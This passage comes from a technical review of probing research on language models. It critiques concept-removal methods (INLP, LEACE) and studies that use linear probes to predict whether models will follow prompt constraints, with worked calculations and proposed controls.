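| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
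| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

The clearest positive result came from removing coarse parts of speech, which lowered BERT's prediction accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 or 5 for random directions. Phrase boundaries were easy for a probe to detect, but removing them slightly improved BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with how much removal hurt predictions (p = 0.871), although six is a very small sample.

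The evidence on grammatical dependency is much weaker, because INLP removed almost all of BERT's 768 dimensions. When the team hid the words that BERT had to predict, removing this property left accuracy at 4.67%, the same as removing random directions.

Restoring the label is also a weaker control than it appears, because knowing that a word is a determiner helps to predict the word whether or not BERT used that information before. In four of the six cases, accuracy ended above its original level, and such a gain can hide damage to other information.

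Random directions can be too lenient a control because activations vary very little along most directions. *Refit the Probe* therefore also used random directions along which the activations varied within 20% as much as along the probe's direction. Removing these still reduced relative accuracy by at most 0.004, so the amount of variation removed could not explain the larger effects the paper found.

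### Correlated features

The main published objection is that a probe's direction may include features that only correlate with the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Many classifiers are trained to maximise the gap between the two classes. If a correlated feature widens that gap for the hardest examples, training gives the feature some weight.

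They tested the consequences on classifiers that did not use the property being removed. One judged whether two sentences contradict each other. Contradictions often contain negation words such as "never", so the team trained this classifier on data in which negation did not vary. They then used INLP to remove negation from its activations. Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data given to INLP, repeated removal eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on negation. A random-direction control might not reveal the error, because INLP had removed features that the classifier needed.

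In a study of instruction following, length could cause the same problem as negation. If failed responses are usually longer than successful ones, removing the "adherence" direction also removes information about length, and the model may write worse just because it lost that information. Crossing prompts and responses so that length is unrelated to the label reduces this risk.

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) responded to the related problem of collateral damage by repeating three of the BERT experiments with different removal methods. Each cell below gives BERT's word accuracy after the property was removed, followed by its accuracy after the same number of random directions were removed. Accuracy before removal was 94.1%.

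| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Part of speech, fine | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property in two of the three cases. With the other methods, removing the property always did more damage. The results support the claim that BERT uses all three properties, but suggest that INLP greatly overestimated how much. Removing grammatical dependency with LEACE lowered performance by about 7 points, compared with 87 in the original study.

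Mean projection and LEACE both remove the whole difference in means, including any part that comes from length, so more precise removal still does not solve the problem of correlated features.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, replied that critics had tested linear removal but not interventions that change a property from one value to another. They compared both kinds on BERT, using sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject. Separate probes, trained on data without the usual correlations, measured how completely an intervention changed the target property (C) and how well it preserved another property (S), both on a scale from 0 to 1. The overall reliability was

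R = 2CS/(C + S).

An intervention that does nothing preserves everything, but its C is zero, so its reliability is also zero. No method was reliable at every layer, but methods that changed singular to plural, or the reverse, were consistently more reliable than removal. These results support the use of interventions in general, but they also support much of the case against removal. The comparison tested only two removal methods, INLP and the related RLACE, so the result may not apply to LEACE.

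### What removal leaves behind

Linear removal can leave information behind in a non-linear form, as it did in the gender experiment. Belrose and colleagues argue that this may not matter much in practice, because there is evidence that networks represent many features linearly. They also suspect that removing every non-linear trace without damaging other information is infeasible in general.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) proposes a non-linear removal method with guarantees under stated conditions. It describes the usual choice as between linear methods, which have proofs, and non-linear methods, which work better in experiments but offer few guarantees. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) finds that non-linear removal loses less of the useful information in activations from LLaMa and DeepSeek models than in those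 from BERT, perhaps because the newer models separate properties more cleanly.

Traces of an adherence signal that remain after its removal mainly weaken negative results. If the removal has no effect on the model's responses, the model may still be using a non-linear version of the signal. If the responses get worse, the remaining traces can't explain the decline, although correlated features might.

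A model can also rebuild information after it is removed from one layer. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, the accuracy of probes on later layers fell by only about 6 to 13 points. Belrose and colleagues addressed this by applying LEACE at every layer in turn, fitting each removal to activations already changed by earlier removals. They removed part-of-speech information from models that generate text one token at a time and measured prediction loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. In LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while removing random directions had no measurable effect.

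In Pythia 12B, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20. A predictor that uses only the frequency of each token would have a loss of 2.66. Pythia therefore did worse than if it had lost all information about the context, so removing part-of-speech information can't fully explain the increase. The edits probably also pushed later layers into states that never occurred in training.

### The normalised drop

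Rocchetti and Ferrara used INLP to compare constraint types. They found the directions for one type, stopping when a probe's accuracy fell below 0.55, and removed them from the activations for another type. They then tested the second type's existing probe without retraining it. The measure was

normalised drop = (base accuracy − accuracy after removal) / (base accuracy − 0.5).

A value of 0 means the probe's performance didn't drop, and 1 means it fell to chance. This measures overlap between probes, not effects on the model's output, because the model doesn't generate any text after the removal.

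The nine-type model from the previous section shows what to expect when constraint types do share a signal. Let the shared and separate signals be equally strong (a = b = 1), and call the separate directions for JSON and word count t_J and t_W. The JSON specialist has weights w = s + t_J, and its accuracy is Φ(√2) ≈ 0.921. The word-count probe has the unit direction

u = (s + t_W)/√2.

Removing u from the activations has the same effect on the JSON probe's scores as changing its weights to

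w′ = w − (w · u)u = s + t_J − ½(s + t_W) = ½s + t_J − ½t_W.

Compliant JSON responses now have an average score of

w′ · (s + t_J) = ½ + 1 = 1.5,

and the standard deviation is ‖w′‖ = √(¼ + 1 + ¼) = √1.5. The accuracy is therefore Φ(1.5/√1.5) = Φ(√1.5) ≈ 0.890, and the normalised drop is

(0.9214 − 0.8897) / (0.9214 − 0.5) ≈ 0.075.

Half of each type's squared signal is shared, although a drop this small might suggest that the two types are nearly independent. The drop is small partly because the removal takes away only a quarter of the JSON signal's squared length. The shared part makes up half of the removed direction's squared length and half of the JSON signal's, and these fractions multiply. Accuracy also falls slowly as a strong signal weakens.

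Other removals give larger drops. The last column shows the drop when the types share nothing (a = 0, b = 1).

| Direction removed | JSON accuracy after removal (a = b = 1) | Normalised drop (a = b = 1) | Normalised drop if nothing is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-count probe | 0.890 | 0.075 | 0 |
| All eight other specialists | 0.854 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Shared direction s | 0.841 | 0.19 | 0 |
| General probe | 0.827 | 0.22 | 0.04 |

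Even removing the shared direction causes a drop of only 0.19, because the JSON probe can still use t_J. A small drop therefore doesn't prove independence. The 0.075 drop should be compared with the drop from removing a random direction, which would be well under 0.001 in 4,096 dimensions. Detecting this difference also requires enough test data. With 200 test responses, an accuracy of 0.92 has a standard error of about 2 points, and removing the word-count direction lowers accuracy by only 3 points.

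Stronger signals make sharing even harder to detect. If both signals are three times as strong (a = b = 3), half of the squared signal is still shared, but removing the word-count direction lowers accuracy by only about 0.0002, because accuracy is very close to 1 with or without that direction.

Like transfer scores, the drops can be asymmetric even when the shared component is equally strong in both types. In the earlier example, a was 1 for both JSON and tone, while b was 3 for JSON and 1 for tone. Removing the JSON direction gives a drop of 0.013 for the tone probe, while removing the tone direction gives a drop of 0.0005 for the JSON probe.

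A large drop can also be misleading, because plain projection removes the average value along a direction as well as the variation around it. This can shift all of a fixed probe's scores past its threshold. For example, if a = b = 1 and JSON activations average 4 along the word-count direction, removing that direction would lower the JSON probe's accuracy to about 0.57, a normalised drop of about 0.84, even though it removes no more of the adherence signal than before. Researchers can avoid this by subtracting the JSON average before the projection and adding it back afterwards, or by measuring the probe's AUROC.

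## Predicting success before the response begins

If a probe could detect from the prompt alone that a model is about to miss a constraint, engineers could intervene before the model starts responding. Heo and colleagues looked for such a signal using labels from the models' own responses, so their results are not subject to the 50% ceiling that applies to Rocchetti and Ferrara's supplied responses.

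### A grid of 500 prompts

In the original IFEval, each kind of constraint comes with its own set of about 20 requests. Heo and colleagues' crossed version, IFEval-simple, instead combines 100 requests written by GPT-4 with each of five constraint types. The constraints are to include certain keywords, avoid certain keywords, use a keyword a set number of times, include placeholders, and end with a given sentence. Their details vary with the request. For example, the required keywords might be "skills" and "career" for a CV, and "syntax" for a joke about a programmer.

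The team ran the prompts through Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-2-13B-chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Phi-3-mini, always choosing the most probable token, and checked each response with a program. They recorded activations at the last token of the prompt (which the paper calls the "first token"), halfway through the response and at its end. Each time, they recorded three layers, which were 16, 32 and 40 in the 13B model and 14, 26 and 32 in the others, so the layer they call "early" is nearly halfway through the network.

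To test linear probes on unseen requests, they trained on 70 requests and tested on the other 30. To test them on unseen constraint types, they trained on four types and tested on the fifth. These are the AUROC scores at the early layer:

| Model | Unseen requests, end of prompt | Unseen requests, mid-response | Unseen requests, end of response | Unseen constraint type, end of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
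| Llama-2-7B | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.55 |

Later layers gave similar or slightly lower scores on unseen requests, except in Phi-3, where the score at the end of the prompt fell to 0.65 at the last layer.

The team concluded that a model's activations may already indicate, before it starts to respond, whether it will follow an instruction. But the probes' scores at the end of the response are surprisingly low for a signal about adherence. By then the text either contains the keywords or doesn't, so if the model kept track of its own compliance, the probes should do much better there than at the prompt. They did no better, and in the middle of the response they were close to chance. Heo and colleagues suggest that activations in the middle mostly carry information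 about the next token.

### A direction for known constraint types

The paper's name for the direction, "instruction-following dimension", is misleading because the probes fail on unseen constraint types. The direction predicts success on new requests only for constraint types in its training data. The team acknowledge this, writing that the result implies there is no "global" dimension that works for every type. They claimed more in the draft they submitted for review. Their conference slides (Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues, 2025, *Do LLMs know internally when they follow or do not follow instructions?*) show a page of that draft, where they wrote that the direction "captures a fundamental aspect of instruction adherence". In the final paper, they replaced this with the statement that the direction does not generalise to unseen types.

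Four training types might be too few for a probe to find a common direction, so the researchers repeated the test with 25 types and 20 requests for each. The probes still failed to generalise well. In the original test, the clearest exception was keyword inclusion, with an AUROC of 0.67 in Llama-2-13B and 0.63 in Phi-3. An uninformative probe's AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.06 on 100 responses, half of them compliant, so 0.67 is unlikely to be chance in a single test, but the researchers ran many. Keyword inclusion is also similar to an instruction in the training data, using a word a set number of times, which requires including the word.

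These results are evidence against a strong common direction but don't rule out a weak one. Success rates differ between the training types, so a probe can reduce its loss by learning to recognise the types, which doesn't help on a new type. The probe also has to fit thousands of weights to only about 400 examples. Balancing successes and failures within each training type would make the test fairer.

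### What the constraint type alone predicts

The same differences in success rate could explain the good scores on unseen requests. Every constraint type appears in both the training and the test data, so a probe can beat chance just by recognising the type.

If such a probe gives each response its type's success rate as a score, its AUROC follows from those rates. In the earlier example with 100 JSON prompts and 100 word-count prompts, the model succeeded on 90 and 30 of them, which gives 120 successes and 80 failures, or 9,600 pairs. In 90 × 70 = 6,300 pairs, the success is a JSON response and the failure is a word-count response, so the probe ranks them correctly. In another 90 × 10 + 30 × 70 = 3,000 pairs, both responses have the same type and the tie counts as half. The AUROC is

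(6,300 + 1,500) / 9,600 ≈ 0.81.

Applying this calculation to the success rates that Heo and colleagues report for their five constraint types gives about 0.81 for Llama-2-7B (the probe scored 0.77), 0.85 for Llama-2-13B (0.83), 0.79 for Mistral (0.74) and 0.91 for Phi-3 (0.88). If the test pooled the five types, as the description of the split suggests, a classifier given only the constraint type would have scored slightly higher than the probe for every model.

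This would explain most of the table. A probe that recognises constraint types would work on new requests but fail on a new type, where all the responses share one type. It would also do no better at the end of the response than at the end of the prompt, because the type is the same at both. The probes may still have picked up some information about individual responses, but the pooled scores are not evidence of it. Separate scores for each constraint type would show whether they did.

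### Adding the direction

The team also tested whether the direction affects what the models write. They took the weights w of a probe trained at the last layer and added a multiple of them to the activation at the end of the prompt:

h′ = h + αw,

where α sets the size of the change. They applied it to every prompt, including those on which the model had already succeeded, and compared it with adding a random direction. The success rates were:

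| Model | Unmodified | Random direction | Probe direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

The probe direction raised success in all four models, and the share of responses that GPT-4 rated as good answers to the request stayed the same or rose slightly. On 500 prompts, though, the gains were only about 10, 20, 30 and 15 more successes. Whether a gain of 10 is meaningful depends on how many responses switched each way. If 30 failures became successes and 20 successes became failures, for instance, the difference could easily be chance.

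The comparison with random directions makes the effect look larger than it is. In Phi-3, the gap between the two directions is 11 points, but 8 of those come from the random direction making performance worse. The results for random directions also varied a lot in Llama-2-13B, with a standard deviation of 0.12 across three runs.

Heo and colleagues trained the probe on all of IFEval-simple, including the prompts they used to test the intervention. In a footnote, they report that they also trained a probe on 70% of the data and applied its direction to the other 30%, with "similar but slightly worse" results, but they give no figures. They explain that they used the full dataset to study variation from the intervention rather than from the data split. The gain was only 2 points, so "slightly worse" could mean that little of it remained.

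The choice of layer also limits what the intervention can show. The model uses the last layer's output at the end of the prompt only to choose the first token of the response. If the team changed the activation only there, the whole effect must come from a different first token, which then influences everything after it. For example, responses that open with a heading may comply more often than responses that open with a pleasantry. The team could test this by giving the unmodified model the same first token as the modified one. If its success rate rose by the same amount, the direction would be a way of choosing a better opening.

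The direction doesn't generalise across constraint types, so there is little reason to expect a single vector to help with all of them. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) uses vectors for specific instructions instead.

### Why rewording moves the activation

To interpret the direction, Heo and colleagues took 20 prompts that forbid certain keywords and changed them in three ways. They made the request more or less familiar, changed the difficulty of the constraint, or reworded the prompt. For each kind of change they wrote five versions of every prompt, averaged their activations and subtracted the average from the original activation:

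δ = h(original) − [h(version 1) + … + h(version 5)] / 5.

They then computed the cosine similarity between δ and the probe's direction. In both Llama-2 models, rewording aligned more closely with the direction than changes in familiarity or difficulty did. They concluded that the direction reflects how a prompt is phrased more than how hard it is, and that this helps explain why prompt engineering works.

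Cosine similarity ignores how far an activation moves. If rewording moves it by 1 unit with a similarity of 0.3, and greater difficulty moves it by 5 units with a similarity of 0.1, greater difficulty moves it further along the direction (0.5 units against 0.3). The projection of δ onto the direction would be a better measure. The experiment also covers only one constraint type, and a direction that mainly encodes constraint type would probably be sensitive to rewording anyway. Changing "do not include the keywords" to "leave out these words" alters the phrase that identifies the type, while adding another forbidden word does not.

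Wording affects whether models comply. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, built ten related versions of each of IFEval's 541 prompts by rewording them, adding a harmless extra constraint, or changing details such as the word count. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, but it passed all ten versions for only about 78% of them, a relative drop of 18.3%. If it had failed each version independently at its original rate, it would have passed all ten for only about 66% of prompts (0.959¹⁰). Its failures therefore seem to cluster on particular prompts, which suggests that some prompts are hard for it however they are worded.

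### Confidence, difficulty and length

Even a probe that predicts success within a constraint type may be detecting a general signal of how likely the model is to do well, rather than one specific to following instructions. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* provides evidence for such general signals in mathematics and coding, where success means a correct answer rather than a particular format. Its linear probes use activations from the connector tokens at the end of the prompt. The layer, token and regularization penalty were chosen on validation data, and the chosen probe was tested once.

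It compared the probes with two classifiers that had no access to the model. One used only the number of words in the prompt, and the other used how often each word appeared, with more weight on rare words. Some of the AUROC scores were:

| Model and task | Probe | Word frequencies | Prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, maths | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
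| Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning, maths | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning, maths | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, code | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, code | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

The Qwen maths rows use a single answer per problem, the GPT-OSS rows use a majority vote over five answers, and the coding rows count a problem as solved if any of five attempts works. The probe usually predicted success best, but prompt length did better for Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths and word frequencies did better for the DeepSeek model on code. An AUROC of 0.81 is less impressive when compared with what the words of the prompt alone predict. In IFEval-simple, length could also help identify the constraint type, since a prompt that quotes a full closing sentence will tend to be longer than one that names two keywords.

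The signal in these experiments doesn't require instruction tuning either. On the MATH benchmark, probes scored 0.77 on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and 0.84 on the instruction-tuned version. So a success signal at the end of the prompt isn't, by itself, evidence of a mechanism for following instructions.

Difficulty is harder to separate from what Heo and colleagues call knowing. A probe at the end of the prompt can at best estimate the probability that the model will succeed, and this probability is also a natural measure of how difficult the prompt is for the model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* uses this probability as one of its definitions of difficulty and compares it with difficulty for people, using competition problems that secondary-school students had attempted. Probes predicted the human difficulty ratings (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) better than they predicted the models'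 own success rates (0.40 to 0.64). The success probes predicted whether the model would fail more accurately than the human ratings did.

A constraint that seems harder to a researcher may therefore be no harder for the model. The rewording experiment can't rule out difficulty as an explanation unless the supposedly harder prompts also lowered the models' success rates.

Models may have more than one confidence signal, so the failure to generalise across constraint types does not necessarily rule out general confidence. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) found several directions that predict whether an answer is correct, each sensitive to the type of data and task, and often nearly orthogonal. Within mathematics, the probes in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* did transfer to some extent. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a probe trained on MATH scored 0.72 on GSM8K, a set of school-level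 word problems, compared with 0.77 for a probe trained on GSM8K. The study did not test transfer from mathematics to code.

Other signals related to confidence are easy to find in activations. In an informal experiment on Llama-3.2-1B, *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* used a linear map to estimate, from the activation at each token, the score the model had given that token before processing it. In most of the later layers, the map explained more than 60% of the variation in this score. A probe at the end of a response could therefore detect whether the model had given the last token a low score, without any information about the constraint.

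Some evidence suggests that ordinary measures of confidence are not enough to predict adherence. Heo et al. (2025), in *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?*, found that existing uncertainty estimation methods perform poorly on instruction following, especially when the errors are subtle. Internal activations helped somewhat but remained inadequate in more complex cases. Dong and colleagues also tried to predict success on their reworded prompts. The prompt's perplexity, a measure of how improbable its text is under the model, was close to useless. A probe at the last prompt token did better than both perplexity and the model's stated confidence. The probe must therefore detect more than the prompt's unfamiliarity, but its advantage could come from recognising the constraint type.

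### Controls that would separate adherence from confidence

A researcher could test whether a probe detects adherence or only general confidence by labeling each response for both correctness and adherence. The prompts could be factual questions with a constraint attached, such as "What is the capital of Australia? End with the words 'Safe travels.'" Some responses will have the right answer and the wrong ending, and others the reverse. A probe that detects only general confidence should also predict whether the answer is correct, and it should predict adherence much less well among responses with correct answers. A probe specific to adherence should still separate compliant from non-compliant responses in that group.

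In the reverse test, the researcher trains a probe to predict correct answers to questions without constraints, then applies it to prompts with constraints. If it predicts adherence as well as the existing adherence probe, general confidence is a sufficient explanation. If it predicts less well, the adherence probe could still be using confidence specific to the constraint type, so the first test is also needed.

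To control for the constraint type and the wording together, a researcher can choose keywords according to how the model behaves. Suppose it nearly always mentions boats when it describes a harbour, and tends to forget an odd word such as "violin":

| Keyword | "Describe a harbour and use the word" | "Describe a harbour without the word" |
|---|---|---|
| boat | Success | Failure |
| violin | Failure | Success |

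Each constraint type and each keyword succeeds half the time, so neither alone predicts the outcome. All four prompts contain the same request and are almost the same length. As with the four-word and seven-word fox prompts, a linear probe can classify all four correctly only if the model has already combined the keyword with the constraint. In practice, the researcher would need many requests and keywords that produce this pattern, and should hold out some of both for testing.

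With existing datasets, a researcher can first fit a regression that predicts adherence from the constraint type, the prompt's length and words, the model's stated confidence and the score of a correctness probe. The researcher then adds the adherence probe's score and measures how much the predictions improve on unseen requests. This is harder with capable models because they rarely fail. At GPT-5's score of 95.9%, a model would fail only about 22 of IFEval's 541 prompts, and those failures would be spread over 25 kinds of constraint.

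## A nine-constraint test of a universal mechanism

Heo and colleagues found no signal of success that carried over to new constraint types, but their main experiments covered only five types, three of them about keywords. In an April 2026 preprint, Rocchetti and Ferrara trained probes on a wider range of nine constraint types in three instruction-tuned models. They concluded that the models have no universal mechanism for following instructions, and instead describe instruction following as "skillful coordination" of separate linguistic skills.

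### The nine types and their labels

The three models were Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma 2 with 2 billion and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. These were the constraint types:

| Constraint type | Options | Source of the texts | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character count | 30, 50, 100, 140, 200 or 280 | Language models, web text | Length of the text |
| Word count | 2 to 21 | Language models, web text | Number of words |
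| Term inclusion | 16 words, such as "dog" and "the" | Language models, web text | Search for the word |
| Term exclusion | The same 16 words | Language models, web text | Search for the word |
| JSON format | 10 subjects, such as an animal or a vehicle | Language models | JSON parser |
| Topic | World, sports, business, technology | News | Dataset label |
| Sentiment | Positive, negative | Film and product reviews | Dataset label |
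| Register | Formal, informal | Text-editing data | Dataset label |
| Toxicity | Toxic, non-toxic | Online comments | Dataset label |

Rocchetti and Ferrara combined five prompt templates with each constraint type's options, 78 in total, to make 390 prompts. In half of the prompt-response pairs, the response follows the instruction. In the other half, it is a correct response to a different option of the same type. They used 70% of the data for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, and trained both linear and multilayer probes.

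If an activation only stored the prompt and the text separately, a linear probe could reach at most 75% accuracy on balanced data with responses swapped in this way, as in the fox example. This limit holds for any number of options if each swap is as common as its reverse. Accuracy above 75% on such data is good evidence that the model has compared the text with the prompt.

The published method suggests that some labels measure something other than the constraint they are named for. The ten JSON options differ only in subject. A swapped failure would be a valid object about a vehicle after a prompt about an animal, and a JSON parser would accept it. On such pairs, the JSON probe has to detect the wrong subject, which makes it more like a topic probe than a format probe. However, one printed example of a failure is a malformed object, which swapping would not produce. If many failures are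 malformed, a probe can detect the broken syntax without information about the prompt.

Swapping also works poorly for term exclusion. A text that avoids "dog" usually avoids "smoker" too, so most swaps between exclusion options would produce another success. The only failures would be texts that happen to contain the forbidden word, and longer texts are more likely to contain it. The word search may also add errors, since a program that matches strings of letters rather than whole words finds "the" in "weather".

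For the two counting types, most failing responses miss the requested length by a wide margin. If every swap is equally likely, swapped responses miss the requested word count by 7 words on average, and only 10% miss it by a single word. The closest character counts are 30 and 50. A probe can do well on these pairs with a rough estimate of length, so its success doesn't show that the model counts.

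### Results and the best case for separate skills

A general probe trained on all nine types did worse than the average specialist in every model:

| Model | General probe | Mean of the nine specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Llama | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Qwen | 0.63 | 0.71 |

When Rocchetti and Ferrara tested each specialist probe on the other types, transfer was weak, but better between types that need similar skills. They then used iterative nullspace projection to remove one type's directions and measured the damage to the probes for other types. Only a few removals had much effect, and the effects were asymmetric. Removing type A's directions could harm the probe for type B even if removing type B's directions didn't harm the probe for type A.

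Probes also detected adherence at different depths, in early layers for structural constraints and in later layers for semantic ones. Across token positions, accuracy stayed near 50% until the end of the prompt and rose sharply when the response began. It then stayed roughly level before peaking at the token that ends the response. The researchers interpret the level stretch as continuous monitoring and the final peak as verification.

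The strongest argument for their conclusion is that these results fit together. If one component checked every constraint, a probe trained on word count should also work on sentiment, and a general probe covering both should perform nearly as well as a separate probe for each. Neither happened in any of the three models, which come from different developers. Probes also transferred better between constraints that require similar skills, as one would expect if the models reuse a few linguistic abilities. Heo and colleagues also found near-chance transfer with the models' own responses, so the result doesn't depend on one way of collecting labels.

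The fact that probes detect structural constraints in earlier layers is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms. A shared component for checking constraints could only act after the model had worked out the relevant property of the text. A model can roughly estimate length from a token's position, but it has to combine many words to determine sentiment. Probes for different constraints could therefore succeed at different depths even if the models compared each property with the prompt in the same way.

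### How much sharing the accuracies allow

The nine-type model introduced earlier, in which specialists can beat a general probe despite a shared signal, can estimate how much sharing these accuracies allow. For Gemma, the specialists' 0.75 implies a² + b² = 0.455, and the general probe's 0.68 implies a² + b²/9 = 0.219. Solving these gives a² = 0.189 and b² = 0.266, so the shared direction would carry 42% of the squared signal. The same calculation for all three models gives:

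| Model | Shared part of the squared signal | Expected accuracy on another type |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 42% | 0.61 |
| Llama | 64% | 0.67 |
| Qwen | 28% | 0.56 |

On this reading, the gaps are compatible with a substantial shared component in every model, though the expected transfer would still look weak, particularly in Qwen.

The reported accuracies are averages over layers and token positions, so these percentages are not measurements. Such averages can't distinguish considerable sharing from none. Suppose half of the averaged scores come from positions before the response, where accuracy is 50%, and the other half come from types with strong but separate signals (a = 0, b = 3). The specialists would then average 0.75 and the general probe 0.67, almost exactly Gemma's results. Comparing the two kinds of probe at the same layer and position would be more informative.

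The transfer matrix is better evidence against a strong common direction, although differences in text sources could also weaken transfer. These differences could explain some of the clustering too, since both counting types and both term types use the same mixture of model-written and web text.

The removal experiment can't establish whether the mechanism is shared. The team describe it as causal, but the normalised drop measures overlap between probes, not effects on the output, and it can be small even when types share a signal. They don't report removing random directions or training probes on arbitrary labels, so there is no baseline for the drops or for how much the probes could have memorised.

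### Planning and the apparent conflict with Heo and colleagues

The claim that the models monitor constraints as they write, instead of planning how to meet them, is based on the probes' near-50% accuracy before the response. As explained earlier, balanced labels on supplied responses would produce this result in any model, so the experiment provides no evidence for or against planning. Rocchetti and Ferrara do not discuss this limitation, which is inferred from their description of the data.

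The rise after the first words is also ambiguous, because the probe has access to more of the text at each token. The peak at the end could reflect a final check, or it could occur only because the last token follows the whole response. Since the models did not write the text, "monitoring" can at most describe how they read it.

The 50% limit also removes the apparent conflict with Heo and colleagues, who could predict success from the end of the prompt. The two studies measured different things:

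| | Heo and colleagues | Rocchetti and Ferrara |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the response | The probed model | Several models and existing texts |
| Typical failure | An unsuccessful attempt at the constraint | A correct answer to a different option |
| End of the prompt | AUROC 0.74 to 0.88 on new requests | Accuracy near 50% |
| End of the response | AUROC 0.72 to 0.86 on new requests | Highest accuracy |
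| New constraint type | Near chance | Weak transfer |

The activation at the end of the prompt could contain information about the label only in the first study. Even in that study, the scores may come largely from differences in success rate between constraint types.

The studies' results also differ at the end of the response, where one found no improvement and the other found its best scores, possibly because they constructed failures differently. A model that tries to avoid a keyword but uses it once narrowly fails, while a swapped response may be wrong by seven words or have the opposite sentiment. Balanced classes also matter because they make the constraint type useless for predicting the label in the swapped data, so training pushes the probe to detect a mismatch between prompt and text.

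Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, looked for planning using responses that the models wrote themselves. They trained small multilayer probes on activations from the prompt alone. The probes predicted properties of the coming response, including its length, the number of steps in a solution to a maths problem and which of four animals would appear in a story. Accuracy fell on a different dataset for the same task but stayed above the baseline. For the choice of animal and for whether an answer was correct, accuracy was high at the start of the response, lower in the middle and higher again towards the end. Heo and colleagues found the same pattern for adherence.

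These results show that accuracy on supplied responses can be at chance even when probes can recover a good deal of information about a model's own response. They are weaker evidence of planning, because a probe could predict length by recognising the kind of question. For example, a question about history may lead to a long answer and a request for a synonym to a short one. The study compares its classification scores with random guessing, but a classifier that used only the words of the prompt would be a stronger baseline.

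Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, separate information that a probe can decode from information that the model uses. They gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet, such as one ending in "fright", and let them write the second. In the larger models of all three families tested, probes at the line break could predict the rhyme word before the second line began. Ma and Rui then replaced the activation at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme in up to 63% of Gemma-3-27B's responses but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, even though probes had predicted the rhyme word well in those models too.

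Model size also matters here. Ma and Rui compared probe accuracy at the line break with accuracy at the first token of the second line. They found no clear advantage for the line break in the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. In Gemma-3, the line break had an advantage at every size, from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. The models that Rocchetti and Ferrara probed are all small by this standard. Their claim that such models do little planning may be right, at least for some constraints, but it needs a different kind of evidence.

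### The comparison with unconstrained prompts

A probe may pick up features that a model computes for any text, such as length or tone, without detecting adherence to the prompt. To check for this, Rocchetti and Ferrara compared constrained prompts with an unconstrained baseline. They report that Llama had signals specific to constraints, while Qwen relied heavily on general features of language modelling. They also report that this specificity was accompanied by better generalization across constraint types.

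The comparison is sound in principle, because a signal that is just as useful when the constraint is missing probably reflects a cue in the text, such as malformed JSON or unusual length.

However, the baseline prompts lacked both the constraint and the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Instruction tuning trains a model on text in this format, so removing the template could change its activations a great deal even if every word of the prompt stayed the same. Llama's apparent response to constraints may therefore be partly a response to the chat format. Separating the two effects requires testing prompts with and without a constraint, each with and without the template.

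The evidence for a link between specificity and generalization comes from three models, and two rankings of three items agree perfectly by chance one time in six. Llama is also the largest of the three and Qwen is the smallest, so a general difference in ability could produce both results.

### Comparing subspaces with PWCCA

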